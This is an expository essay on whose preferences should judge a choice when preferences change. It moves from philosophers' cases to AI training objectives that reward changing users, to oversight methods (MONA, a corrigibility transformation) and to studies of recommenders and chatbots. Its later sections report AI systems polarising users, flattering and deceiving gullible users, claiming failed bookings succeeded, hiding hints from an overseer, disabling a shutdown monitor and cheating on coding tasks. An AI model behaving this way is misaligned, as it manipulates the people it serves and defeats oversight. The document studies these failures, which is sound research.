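If we judge by Aneri's preferences before the change, conservation wins 8 to 3. Most people make most decisions this way, and it respects the only Aneri who exists so far. But it also lets her decide how her later self will live, even though that self may have different preferences. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can release him from it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he later begs her. If he does lose his ideals, keeping her promise will mean enforcing his earlier preferences over his current ones.

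An earlier wish does not seem to deserve respect just because it came first. Parfit also imagines that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet. This wish was not conditional on his continuing to have it, so it did not lapse on its own terms when he lost interest. Even so, few people would think that he now has a reason to write poems. Parfit used the case against the view that a rational person should be neutral between all the times of their life, since full neutrality would give weight to the abandoned ambition. The case is equally awkward for anyone who wants Aneri's present values to bind her for good, because in twenty years they may have the same standing as the wish to be a poet.

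Someone who controls the change can evade this rule by acting sooner. A police recruiter who befriends Aneri a year before she applies can alter the values she will use when she chooses. The rule then protects the change he made, because any attempt to restore her old values has to satisfy her new ones.

### Judging by the self who results

If Aneri joins the police, her later self will approve of that choice by 9 to 4, and if she takes the conservation job, her later self will approve of that by 8 to 3. Judged by her later preferences, either choice will turn out to have been right. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, objects that a rule like this is useless to someone deciding, since Aneri would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what she ought to do. He also describes the opposite case, in which a bachelor will turn out to have chosen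 wrongly either way, because he will wish he were single if he marries and wish he were married if he doesn't.

Approving of a choice afterwards can also do very little to justify it. In an example from Pettigrew, Deborah has a virus that will clear up in three months. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She wants to wait. But if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and will prefer having had them to having had any other child. It would be strange to treat this future preference as a reason to conceive now.

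*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses the philosopher Richard Arneson's example of a pill that would make a man lose interest in his wife, friends and career and want only to read about science. He would be more satisfied over his life as a whole. Anyone who could give out such pills could therefore meet a standard of lifetime satisfaction without improving anything else.

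Controlling what people are able to get can also change what they want. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he didn't want them. Elster called preferences adaptive when they shrink to fit what is available without the person intending it. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. On his account, one sign of an adaptive preference is that the old wants come back when the options do, whereas changes that people learn from experience tend to last. If a ruler's choices are judged only by people's final satisfaction, a ruler who takes something away and waits for people to stop missing it will be judged to have done well.

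Bykvist's own proposal gives a verdict that doesn't depend on the choice. Each possible self judges only the life it would lead, and we compare those judgements. Aneri would rate her life at 8 if she became a conservation officer and 9 if she became a police officer, so the police job is better for her.

Bykvist's best argument is a case where one possible self detests two lives, rating each at −20, and the other loves both, rating each at 20. Both selves are indifferent between the lives, yet it would be absurd to say that which life the person gets makes no difference to them. The proposal does require us to compare how strongly two different selves feel, at least when both like their lives or both dislike them. Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

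But the recruiter can still win by making sure that police officers are very pleased with their jobs. Bykvist assumes that all the attitudes in his model are rational, autonomous and authentic, so a brainwashed officer's 9 would not count. Only that assumption keeps manipulators out, and he offers no test for it. He also doesn't think that full information would make a person's present and future selves agree. A bachelor who wants marriage only if he would go on wanting it will change his mind on learning that he wouldn't, but one who thinks marriage sacred may not.

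### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew would let all of a person's selves count. The value of an option is a weighted sum of how the person's past, present and future selves would rate it, where the future selves are those who would exist if the person took that option. Leave the past out for a moment, and give the present Aneri a weight of $w$ and the later one $1-w$. The conservation job scores 8 at any weight, since both selves would rate it at 8. The police job scores

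$$3w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 6w$$

This is more than 8 only if $w$ is below one sixth. With equal weights, conservation wins by 8 to 6.

Now suppose that Aneri longed to join the police as a girl, and would then have rated the police job at 10 and conservation at 2. With weights of 0.3 for the past, 0.4 for the present and 0.3 for the future, the police job wins by 6.9 to 6.2. If we leave out her past preferences and keep the other two weights in proportion, it loses by 8 to about 5.6, so the result depends on whether the past counts. Pettigrew thinks that it sometimes should, when the present self has benefited from sacrifices that earlier selves made. If so, a recruiter who influences children's preferences by giving talks in primary schools could also affect which job they should choose decades later.

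The same kind of sum appears in economics as a description of how people choose their outlook. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose that people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences, and that they weigh a possible worldview partly by its own lights and partly by those of the one they already have. In the formal version, a person with worldview $\alpha$ picks a new one, $\alpha'$, to maximise

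$$(1-\lambda)\,U(\alpha', z(\alpha')) + \lambda\,U(\alpha, z(\alpha'))$$

where $z(\alpha')$ is what they would do if they held the new worldview, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the present one. Worldviews lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and Bernheim and colleagues prove that in their basic model with two actions the best choice is always at one end of the scale. Someone who is going to change their outlook to suit their life may as well do it thoroughly. If $\lambda$ is small, people can make themselves content with almost anything, which makes them pleasant company and easy to exploit.

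A weighted sum is harder to manipulate than the later self's verdict alone, but the recruiter can still manipulate it by making the later self more enthusiastic. With equal weights, the police job overtakes conservation if training can push Aneri's later rating above 13. We could prevent this by putting every self on the same scale. For example, the Zero-One Rule, one of several that Pettigrew considers, gives each self's worst option 0 and its best option 1. The conservation job then scores 1 and the police job $1-w$, where $w$ is the present Aneri's weight, so conservation wins whenever $w$ is above 0. This stops the recruiter from changing the result by making her later self more enthusiastic, but it would also stop a teacher who knew that she would flourish in a career she doesn't yet like.

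If every year of Aneri's life has equal weight, a conversion at 25 creates far more votes in its favour than one at 60. Pettigrew takes up Parfit's idea that we may care less about later selves who have less in common with us. Weighting later selves this way would reduce the gain from a drastic conversion. It gives less protection against a slow one if Aneri reconsiders her plans every year, because each year's self is close to the last and the weights are reset around her current self.

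### Requiring every self to agree

Under the remaining rule, a change is good only if the person prefers it by both their old preferences and their new ones. This rule doesn't settle Aneri's choice, because her present self prefers conservation and her police self prefers the police. It does settle the case of the person with \$120 to spend over three months, who should move from the sophisticated plan to the slightly thriftier one because all three monthly selves prefer it.

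*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) is the most ambitious attempt to build on agreement. It uses "adaptive" in a different sense from Elster's. Tastes are adaptive if a person who prefers $y$ to $x$ while used to $x$ will still prefer $y$ once used to $y$. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. People with adaptive tastes resist change, including a change back to what they had before.

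He then considers sequences of steps, each of which the person prefers to staying put, by the tastes they have at the time. His test is whether such a sequence can lead back to where it began. If it can, a person may welcome every step and end up with exactly what they had at the start, and we can't call the steps improvements. Adaptive tastes alone do not rule this out. Suppose there are three baskets of goods, and the person ranks them according to which one they are used to:

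| Used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

This person will willingly go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and will be glad of each step afterwards. A seller could charge a small fee for each step and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Bykvist had used the same three rankings, with lives instead of baskets, to show that agreement between pairs of selves can be cyclic.

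Von Weizsäcker proves that a sequence of improvements cannot run in a circle if tastes are adaptive and meet some further conditions. Small changes in the goods or in the person's tastes must not reverse a clear preference, and more of everything must always be better. The third condition concerns indifference curves, which join baskets that a person rates equally. If two sets of tastes give different curves through the same basket, those curves must not meet anywhere else. With more than two goods, he needs a further assumption. Conversely, he proves that under certain conditions tastes must be adaptive if no sequence of improvements runs in a circle.

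The full proof is long, but he gives a short one for people who enjoy each basket most when they are used to it. Let $U(x;\rho(y))$ be how much someone enjoys basket $x$ with the tastes that come from being used to $y$. If they welcome a move from $x_0$ to $x_1$, then

$$U(x_0;\rho(x_0)) < U(x_1;\rho(x_0)) \le U(x_1;\rho(x_1))$$

The first step holds because they prefer the new basket, and the second because getting used to it can only help. So their enjoyment of what they have, judged by their tastes at the time, rises with every move and can never return to its starting level. Bykvist would compare the same quantity, each self's rating of its own life.

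Ruling out circles stops the seller from charging endless fees, but a person can still be led somewhere they would have refused to go. Someone used to A may prefer A to B, but a chain of small, welcome steps may take them from A to B. If no such chain leads back, von Weizsäcker is inclined to call B better. Whoever picks the steps therefore has great power over where people end up. Von Weizsäcker is fairly relaxed about this, and praises entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have voted against but later approve of. But if people are as conservative as he believes, they will come to approve of many things simply because those things have already happened.

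A person's possible future selves can also agree on the wrong life. In another of Bykvist's cases, a woman can lead one of two lives. If she leads the first, she is indifferent to it and rates the second at −2. If she leads the second, she likes it, rating it 6, but rates the first at 8. Both selves prefer the first life, but she would like the life she has only if she led the second. Bykvist favors the second life. One could object that she would spend it regretting that she hadn't led the first, but he takes her 6 to be a rating of her life as a whole, including any regrets.

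*Beyond Revealed Preference*, by Bernheim and Rangel, gives a stricter version of the rule that avoids circles under weak assumptions. One option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second, in any situation, when the first is available. In the three-basket case, the person used to C would choose A over B, so B no longer counts as better than A, and the other two comparisons fail in the same way. The seller can no longer argue that each step is an improvement, but nobody can argue that the steps are harmful either.

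This makes it easy to escape an unfavourable verdict. If Aneri would choose conservation in every situation she might face, the recruiter only has to create one in which she would choose the police to remove the verdict against him. The outcome then depends on the default. If her father had already enrolled her at the police academy, he wouldn't need to persuade her of anything, because her selves don't agree on withdrawing her.

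## When does aiming at a person's satisfaction reward changing the person?

The police recruiter in the last section could get around several rules for judging Aneri's choice by changing the person whose verdict those rules relied on. Training can lead an AI system to do the same without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including changing people if they give higher scores afterwards. The strength of this pressure depends on whose preferences the objective uses to score each step.

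Carroll and colleagues compare several objectives, of which two come closest to ordinary ideas of satisfaction. The real-time objective scores each step by the preferences the principal holds at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

Here $\xi$ is the complete history of states, preference states and actions. This is the running total from Bob's case. The final objective scores every step, including the earliest, by the preferences the principal holds at the end:

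$$U_{\text{F}}(\xi)=R_{\theta_H}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_H}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

The real-time objective has some appeal because the person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it. The final objective does too, because people often understand an experience better when they look back on it.

The table gives Bob's totals under both objectives if the system never shows him conspiracy content and if it always does.

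| Steps | Real-time, never | Real-time, always | Final, never | Final, always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |

Under the real-time objective, converting Bob scores the same as inaction over two steps and higher only over three or more. Under the final objective, converting him scores higher from the first step, because a single showing leaves him glad of it.

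Natural Bob's dislike has no effect on the final objective. Even if he rated the first showing at minus a million, the system would still do best by converting him, because influenced Bob would later score that showing at 100. Under the real-time objective, a strong enough dislike can at least delay the conversion. The final objective compares lives much as Bykvist proposed, with each possible self rating the life it would lead, but without his assumption that those selves' attitudes are rational and autonomous.

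### Which training methods resemble which objective

Training a recommender system by reinforcement learning resembles optimizing the real-time objective. Designers usually treat a click or some other sign of engagement as the reward for a step, and people click according to their frame of mind at the time. Many designers train on old logs or simulated users instead of live users, but the logs and simulations still reflect what people did in the mood they were in.

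Learning from retrospective human ratings is closer to the final objective. In the original version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people watched clips of an agent's behaviour and said which they preferred. A rater whose opinion shifts during a clip will judge all of it by the opinion they end up with. If we treat each small piece of a language model's text as a step, the rater judges the opening of a response after reading the rest, which may have flattered them, sounded authoritative or left out something inconvenient. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to say what people want to hear.

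These matches are loose. If we treat a whole response as one step, the same training is short-sighted, because it doesn't reward the model for how the conversation goes afterwards. The match also depends on small design choices. A company that collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply, and trained its chatbot to maximise the total, would be close to the real-time objective. If it collected one rating at the end of each conversation, it would be close to the final objective.

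The people who rate the system may also not be the people it serves. If a company hires raters, training rewards the system for influencing them, and whatever habits it learns affect users. The learned reward then combines many people's judgements, made in many frames of mind, and matches neither formula exactly. The next section covers experiments on whether systems trained in these ways learn to change people.

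### How special is Bob?

Bob's example uses payoffs chosen to make a point, so it alone doesn't show that the real-time objective often rewards influence. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of problems. These problems have finitely many situations and no randomness. The principal has two possible preference states, original and changed. The agent can reach a particular situation in which a particular action permanently moves the principal from the original state to the changed one.

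The theorem compares long-run averages. Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average real-time score per step if the agent starts from situation $s$ and preference state $\theta$ and follows policy $\pi$ forever. Suppose there is some policy $\pi$ for which

$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_{\text{changed}})-\max_{\pi'}\bar r(\pi',s_0,\theta_{\text{original}})>\epsilon$$

where $s_0$ is the starting situation, $s'$ is the situation just after the change, $\pi'$ ranges over the policies that never change the principal, and $\epsilon$ is some positive number. Then, for any long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal under the real-time objective changes the principal. In other words, if the agent can satisfy the changed person better on average than it could ever satisfy the original one, a long enough horizon makes it optimal to change them.

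The proof constructs a policy that goes as quickly as possible to where the change can happen, makes the change and then serves the changed person well. The initial loss may be very large, but it is fixed. The gain is at least $\epsilon$ per step in the long run, so the total gain exceeds the loss once the horizon is long enough.

The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he reverts to his old self whenever the system does nothing. If we make his conversion permanent, the theorem applies and the totals in the table stay the same. Even if natural Bob scores the first showing at −10,000, each later showing still scores 90 more than inaction, so conversion has the higher total from 113 steps on, which is under four months at one item a day.

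The condition can hold whether the change is good or bad. For example, a tutor whose pupil comes to love mathematics may satisfy it. The condition also relies on comparing scores given in two different preference states, which is as doubtful here as it was for the running total. The theorem does show that a person's objection to being changed, however strong, offers only temporary protection if the objective counts it once and counts their later contentment at every step.

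The theorem also assumes that the agent gives distant steps full weight. A designer could instead use exponential discounting, with a factor of $\gamma$ per step. If the interaction never ends, permanently converting Bob then gives the agent a higher discounted total only if $\gamma$ is above 0.55, or above about 0.991 if he scores the first showing at −10,000. With discounting, a strong objection can therefore be enough to stop the agent from converting him. But an agent that has to plan far ahead needs a $\gamma$ close to 1, where this protection is weakest.

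### What a shorter horizon changes

If long horizons reward influence, one remedy is to shorten them. Carroll and colleagues find that researchers had disagreed about this remedy. Some recommended short horizons, while others gave examples where short horizons cause the problem. Carroll and colleagues trace the disagreement to three separate effects.

A shorter horizon makes some kinds of influence impossible to learn. If it takes ten conversations to talk someone into a new political outlook, a system that trains on single conversations never finishes the job and never gets a reward for it. A shorter horizon also leaves less time to profit from influence that the system can carry out. This is what protects Bob at a horizon of two under the real-time objective. (Under the final objective, even a horizon of one is too long.)

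The third effect works the other way, because a short horizon can leave out later losses caused by influence. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that a normal user's engagement is 10 for news and 15 for clickbait. After clickbait, the user is disillusioned for the next step, and their engagement is only 3 for news and 0 for more clickbait. An item of news restores their trust.

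A recommender that looks one step ahead serves clickbait to every normal user, because clickbait scores 15 and news scores 10. Clickbait leaves the user disillusioned, so the recommender then has to serve news for a score of 3, after which trust returns and it serves clickbait again. It averages 9 per step. A recommender that looks two steps ahead starts with news, because clickbait would lower the next step's score. If it replans at every step, always looking two steps ahead, it serves only news and averages 10. Only the one-step recommender misleads users, and doing so lowers its own average score.

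One small exception is that if the interaction has a fixed end, a far-sighted recommender will still serve clickbait at the last step, when there is no future trust left to lose. The longer horizon deters clickbait only as long as the user's disappointment will affect a score the agent still counts.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and the attempt succeeded. They warn that the same change could reward a system for building up a habit of compulsive viewing, which a one-step system would have no time to do. Their example is hypothetical, and they leave open whether real recommenders discover such strategies.

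A single kind of influence can also have more than one threshold. In another of their constructed examples, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Changing the person earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative. Changing the person is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive, but lengthening it further to 20 would remove it. A designer would need to know how the rewards from each kind of influence change over time to choose a good horizon, and few designers will know that about real users.

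It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked each video by predicting how long the viewer would go on watching in that session. Although it chose one video at a time, the number it maximised included the effects of that choice on later viewing. If a company repeatedly retrains such a system on what viewers did under the latest version, it is in effect using a standard method of long-horizon reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate predictions the system would converge on the policy that is best over the whole session. They add that real systems are messier because predictions are imperfect and viewers' habits shift. Still, the effective horizon may be as long as the period covered by the longest-term measure the system uses.

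### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

A one-step agent would be more useful if somebody told it which actions were likely to turn out well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to train agents this way. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Its purpose is to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward by means its designers would reject, in cases where the trick takes several steps. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

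$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent gets no credit for the rewards that later steps actually bring.

In the clickbait example, clickbait earns 5 more immediate reward than news but reduces reward at the next step by 7. If the overseer foresees the full loss and subtracts 7 from clickbait's score, the agent serves news. Any estimate above 5 gives the same result, but if the overseer estimates the loss at 4, the agent serves clickbait. In a small grid-world experiment, Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that better forecasts made the one-step agent behave as intended more consistently.

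They prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has a reason to control the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval, but no reason to control any later state or reward. (A later section explains the causal diagrams behind the proof.) This helps Bob if he gives the approval at each step himself. Natural Bob disapproves of conspiracy content, and the agent gains nothing by converting him into someone who approves more, because it doesn't count his later approval. But if something else turns him into a conspiracy theorist, influenced Bob will approve of every video, and the agent will keep him as he is.

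The agent can still gain approval by misleading the overseer about its current action, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not prevent sycophancy in a single reply. Letting the agent explain its action before the overseer decides may make the overseer's forecast better informed, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade. Each step must therefore be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and that it cannot do unacceptable harm on its own.

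The overseer must also judge an action by its expected results, without waiting to see the actual ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. They built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA. The hints came back when they based MONA's approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. A recommender whose "approval" was a measure of later engagement would have the same flaw, and could regain its incentive to change its users.

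Even an overseer who forecasts perfectly may approve of the wrong thing. Suppose three steps remain and the overseer predicts Bob's real-time total. Showing him the content scores −100 now and a forecast 200 later, for a total of 100. Doing nothing scores 10 now and a forecast 20 later, for a total of 30. The MONA agent therefore converts him, as an ordinary agent would. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, with ideal approval, MONA finds a policy that is optimal under the original objective. They present this as evidence that MONA need not sacrifice performance, but it also means that if the original objective rewards changing the principal, an ideal forecast of that objective does too.

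The forecast protects Bob only if the overseer uses a different standard. If natural Bob judges all three steps, showing the content throughout scores −300 and doing nothing scores 30, so the agent leaves him alone. MONA lets the overseer apply such a standard one step at a time, but someone still has to choose it. An overseer could also miss a slow change, approving a long series of recommendations that each look harmless while the person's tastes drift. The agent would have had no reason to aim for this drift, but under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, the objective could still create an incentive to influence the person.

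The method's drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it, because no overseer would have approved it. Still, if the forecasts correctly describe how things would go with an expert in charge from the next step on, the agent does at least as well as that expert, and may do better.

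An overseer could widen the range of acceptable plans with help from, for instance, a research team or a prediction market. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the market's traders would be betting on the score. If they noticed the hints in the loan summaries, they might correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve of the trick without knowing about it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for existing systems, which they thought people could still monitor and correct.

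### Removing the reason to resist correction

An agent may also have a reason to influence its principal other than making them easier to please. If the principal changes their mind, they may change the agent's instructions, and the agent will then do worse by the old ones, so it may gain by preventing the change of mind. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to remove this incentive. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid updates to its goal that arrive through designated channels.

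Suppose an assistant's current project is worth 10 by its present goal. There is an even chance that the principal will lose interest and send new instructions, which would make the project worth 0. The assistant can prevent this by persuading the principal beforehand to stay interested, but doing so reduces the total value by 1. Persuading the principal is therefore worth 9, while leaving them alone is worth 5 on average, so the assistant does best by persuading them.

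Hudson first gives the agent the ability to refuse any update at no cost. Persuasion then becomes a waste of effort, because leaving the principal alone and refusing the update is worth 10. The second step is to reward the agent as if it had refused, whether or not it does, and to add a small bonus for accepting:

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{I}(i=1)$$

Here $a$ is the action apart from the decision about updates, and $i$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them, so $\mathbb{I}(i=1)$ equals $i$. $Q(s,a_0)$ is the total the agent could expect under its original goal after taking action $a$ and refusing updates. In the example, persuading the principal scores 9 and leaving them alone scores 10, and accepting updates adds $\delta$ to either score. The best choice is therefore to leave the principal alone and accept whatever instructions come. The agent receives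 this reward as soon as it chooses, before the action takes effect, and counts no later rewards, so it gains nothing by changing how its choice is scored.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that it performs as well as the original until the first update request. The proof assumes that the original goal does not value the agent having any particular goal for its own sake, and that the world responds to the agent's actions the same way whatever goal the agent has. The designer must also let the agent refuse updates without penalty and ensure that interfering with the channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

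Both MONA and Hudson's method train an agent to maximise a one-step reward that includes a forecast. An overseer makes the forecast in MONA, and the agent makes it in Hudson's method. Because it makes its own forecasts, an agent with a goal transformed by Hudson's method can still find moves that an overseer would not foresee, like AlphaGo's Move 37, and it keeps its full ability to plan until someone asks it to change course. The transformation removes the agent's incentive to stop Bob from sending an update, but otherwise leaves its ranking of actions unchanged. If the goal is to maximise Bob's real-time total and three steps remain, showing him the content is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth 30, both before and after the transformation, so the agent still gains by converting him.

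Hudson's experiment with three language models shows the same division. The models had coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when the prompt stated that they could, and 1% of the time when it gave them the transformed goal instead. With the transformed goal, they still cheated in about 92% of cases. The experiment tested instructions in a prompt, and training on the transformed reward might have different effects.

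Corrigibility also conflicts with precommitment. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food. If those requests arrive through a designated channel, a corrigible assistant will accept them, so she can't use it to bind herself. The assistant's designer could exclude such requests from the channel, but would then have to decide in advance which of Alice's changes of mind should count.

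The method needs somebody who will notice that something has gone wrong and ask for a correction, but unlike MONA, it doesn't need an overseer who can evaluate plans. If Bob is the only person who can send updates, natural Bob must send one before the first video converts him, because influenced Bob will be happy with the system as it is.

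## Do trained systems learn to change people or to exploit their feedback?

An objective can reward a system for changing people even if no system trained on it ever learns to do so. Training may never find a sequence of actions that changes people, or it may find an easier way to get a high score. For example, a chatbot can often get a good rating by telling a comforting lie, even if the lie doesn't change what the user wants. To interpret a study, we need to know whether people's preferences, their beliefs, or only their feedback changed. We also need to know whether the people were real and whether the change raised the system's reward.

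### Polarising users first and pleasing them later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a small simulation in which a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns one point per click. A simulated user consists mainly of three click probabilities, one per source. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. When left-wing users see a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research showing that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

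Suppose each right-wing article shown multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article by 1.1. A recommender that shows 30 left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. One that shows seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones gets about 18.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward will follow each action. The recommender had access only to its past recommendations and the resulting clicks, with no information about how users change. With left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then showed mainly left-wing articles, which the users had become keener on.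 It did the reverse with right-wing users, and followed the same pattern with users who had not appeared in training.

The recommender made no such detour with the centrist user, whom the simulation does not allow it to polarise. This suggests that it polarised the others because doing so increased its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation in a similar way. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, with the same training, in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. This is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence, because it excludes a recommender that shifts people's tastes by accident, which would behave the same way in both worlds.

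If we take the chance of clicking as a measure of preference, the recommender changed preferences and earned more because of it. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had written the polarising effect into them. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, rather than the "deep" form that large platforms use. Their result shows that a learner can find such a plan from clicks alone. It says much less about how often a real recommender would find one among millions of items and far less predictable people. The plan wasn't especially lucrative either. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps, and then stuck with the source that had the best click rate so far, earned a similar total. (Random recommendations polarise users a little too, so the crude rule was not free of influence.)

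### Chatbots that learn whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot had learned some harmful behaviors.

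| Conversation | What the chatbot learned to do | What this changes in the user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk with someone drawn to a harmful habit | Encourage the habit | Perhaps nothing, since the user already wanted encouragement |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Claim that the booking worked, or steer the user away from booking | Beliefs about the booking, or plans |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks | Beliefs about the risks, and what the user goes on to do |
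| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user | Perhaps nothing |

Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming". They avoid the word "tampering" because they think it suggests a deeper, more lasting change, such as a change in the user's values. They accept that the mathematics could describe their results as either gaming or tampering, but the simpler interpretation is that the chatbot exploited flaws in how people give feedback.

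In one version of the therapy setting, a minority of users were gullible and the rest were independent-minded. Even when only 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else sound advice. It had to tell the groups apart to get good ratings from both, because gullible users rewarded encouragement and the others rewarded sound advice. Background notes on each user made this easier, but the chatbot still targeted the right users when the notes did not call them gullible.

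Such a narrow habit is hard to detect. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gullible users scored no worse than the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores of harmful chatbots but did little to stop the harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

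No real users took part, and some of the settings were contrived. The booking tool consistently failed, and simulated users who took up the harmful activity enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and harm did not increase markedly. Their experiments therefore could not have detected a chatbot that slowly changes what people want over weeks of conversation, and they provide no evidence against one.

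### The part user ratings played in GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

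User approval also helped the update pass OpenAI's pre-release checks. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. User approval had already influenced the model in training, so a check based on the same kind of approval was unlikely to correct any problems it had caused.

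This episode involved real people and a system that was rewarded for pleasing them. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. OpenAI described a model that exploited people's liking for agreement, but did not report whether users' beliefs or preferences had changed.

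Earlier the same week, OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if people tire of flattery. But as the last section showed, counting satisfaction over a longer period can also reward a system for making people easier to satisfy.

### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

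People often rate advice before they can know whether it was any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied what happens if they rate it afterwards. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot knows each product's features and the shopper does not. The researchers scored the true value of the outcome as follows:

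- −1 if the shopper buys something that fails the requirement
- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the purchase is suitable

As the chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of each conversation, its ratings rose steadily while the true value fell below zero. In one case, it told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

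Instead of asking for a rating right away, Liang and colleagues simulate what happens after the conversation and show the rater the result first. A shopper's forecast of how a purchase will turn out depends on what the chatbot has said, so a chatbot can raise an immediate rating by exaggerating. The simulation doesn't take the product's features from the chatbot, so the chatbot gains nothing by misdescribing them. A larger language model did the rating during training, but Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 real people.

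| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
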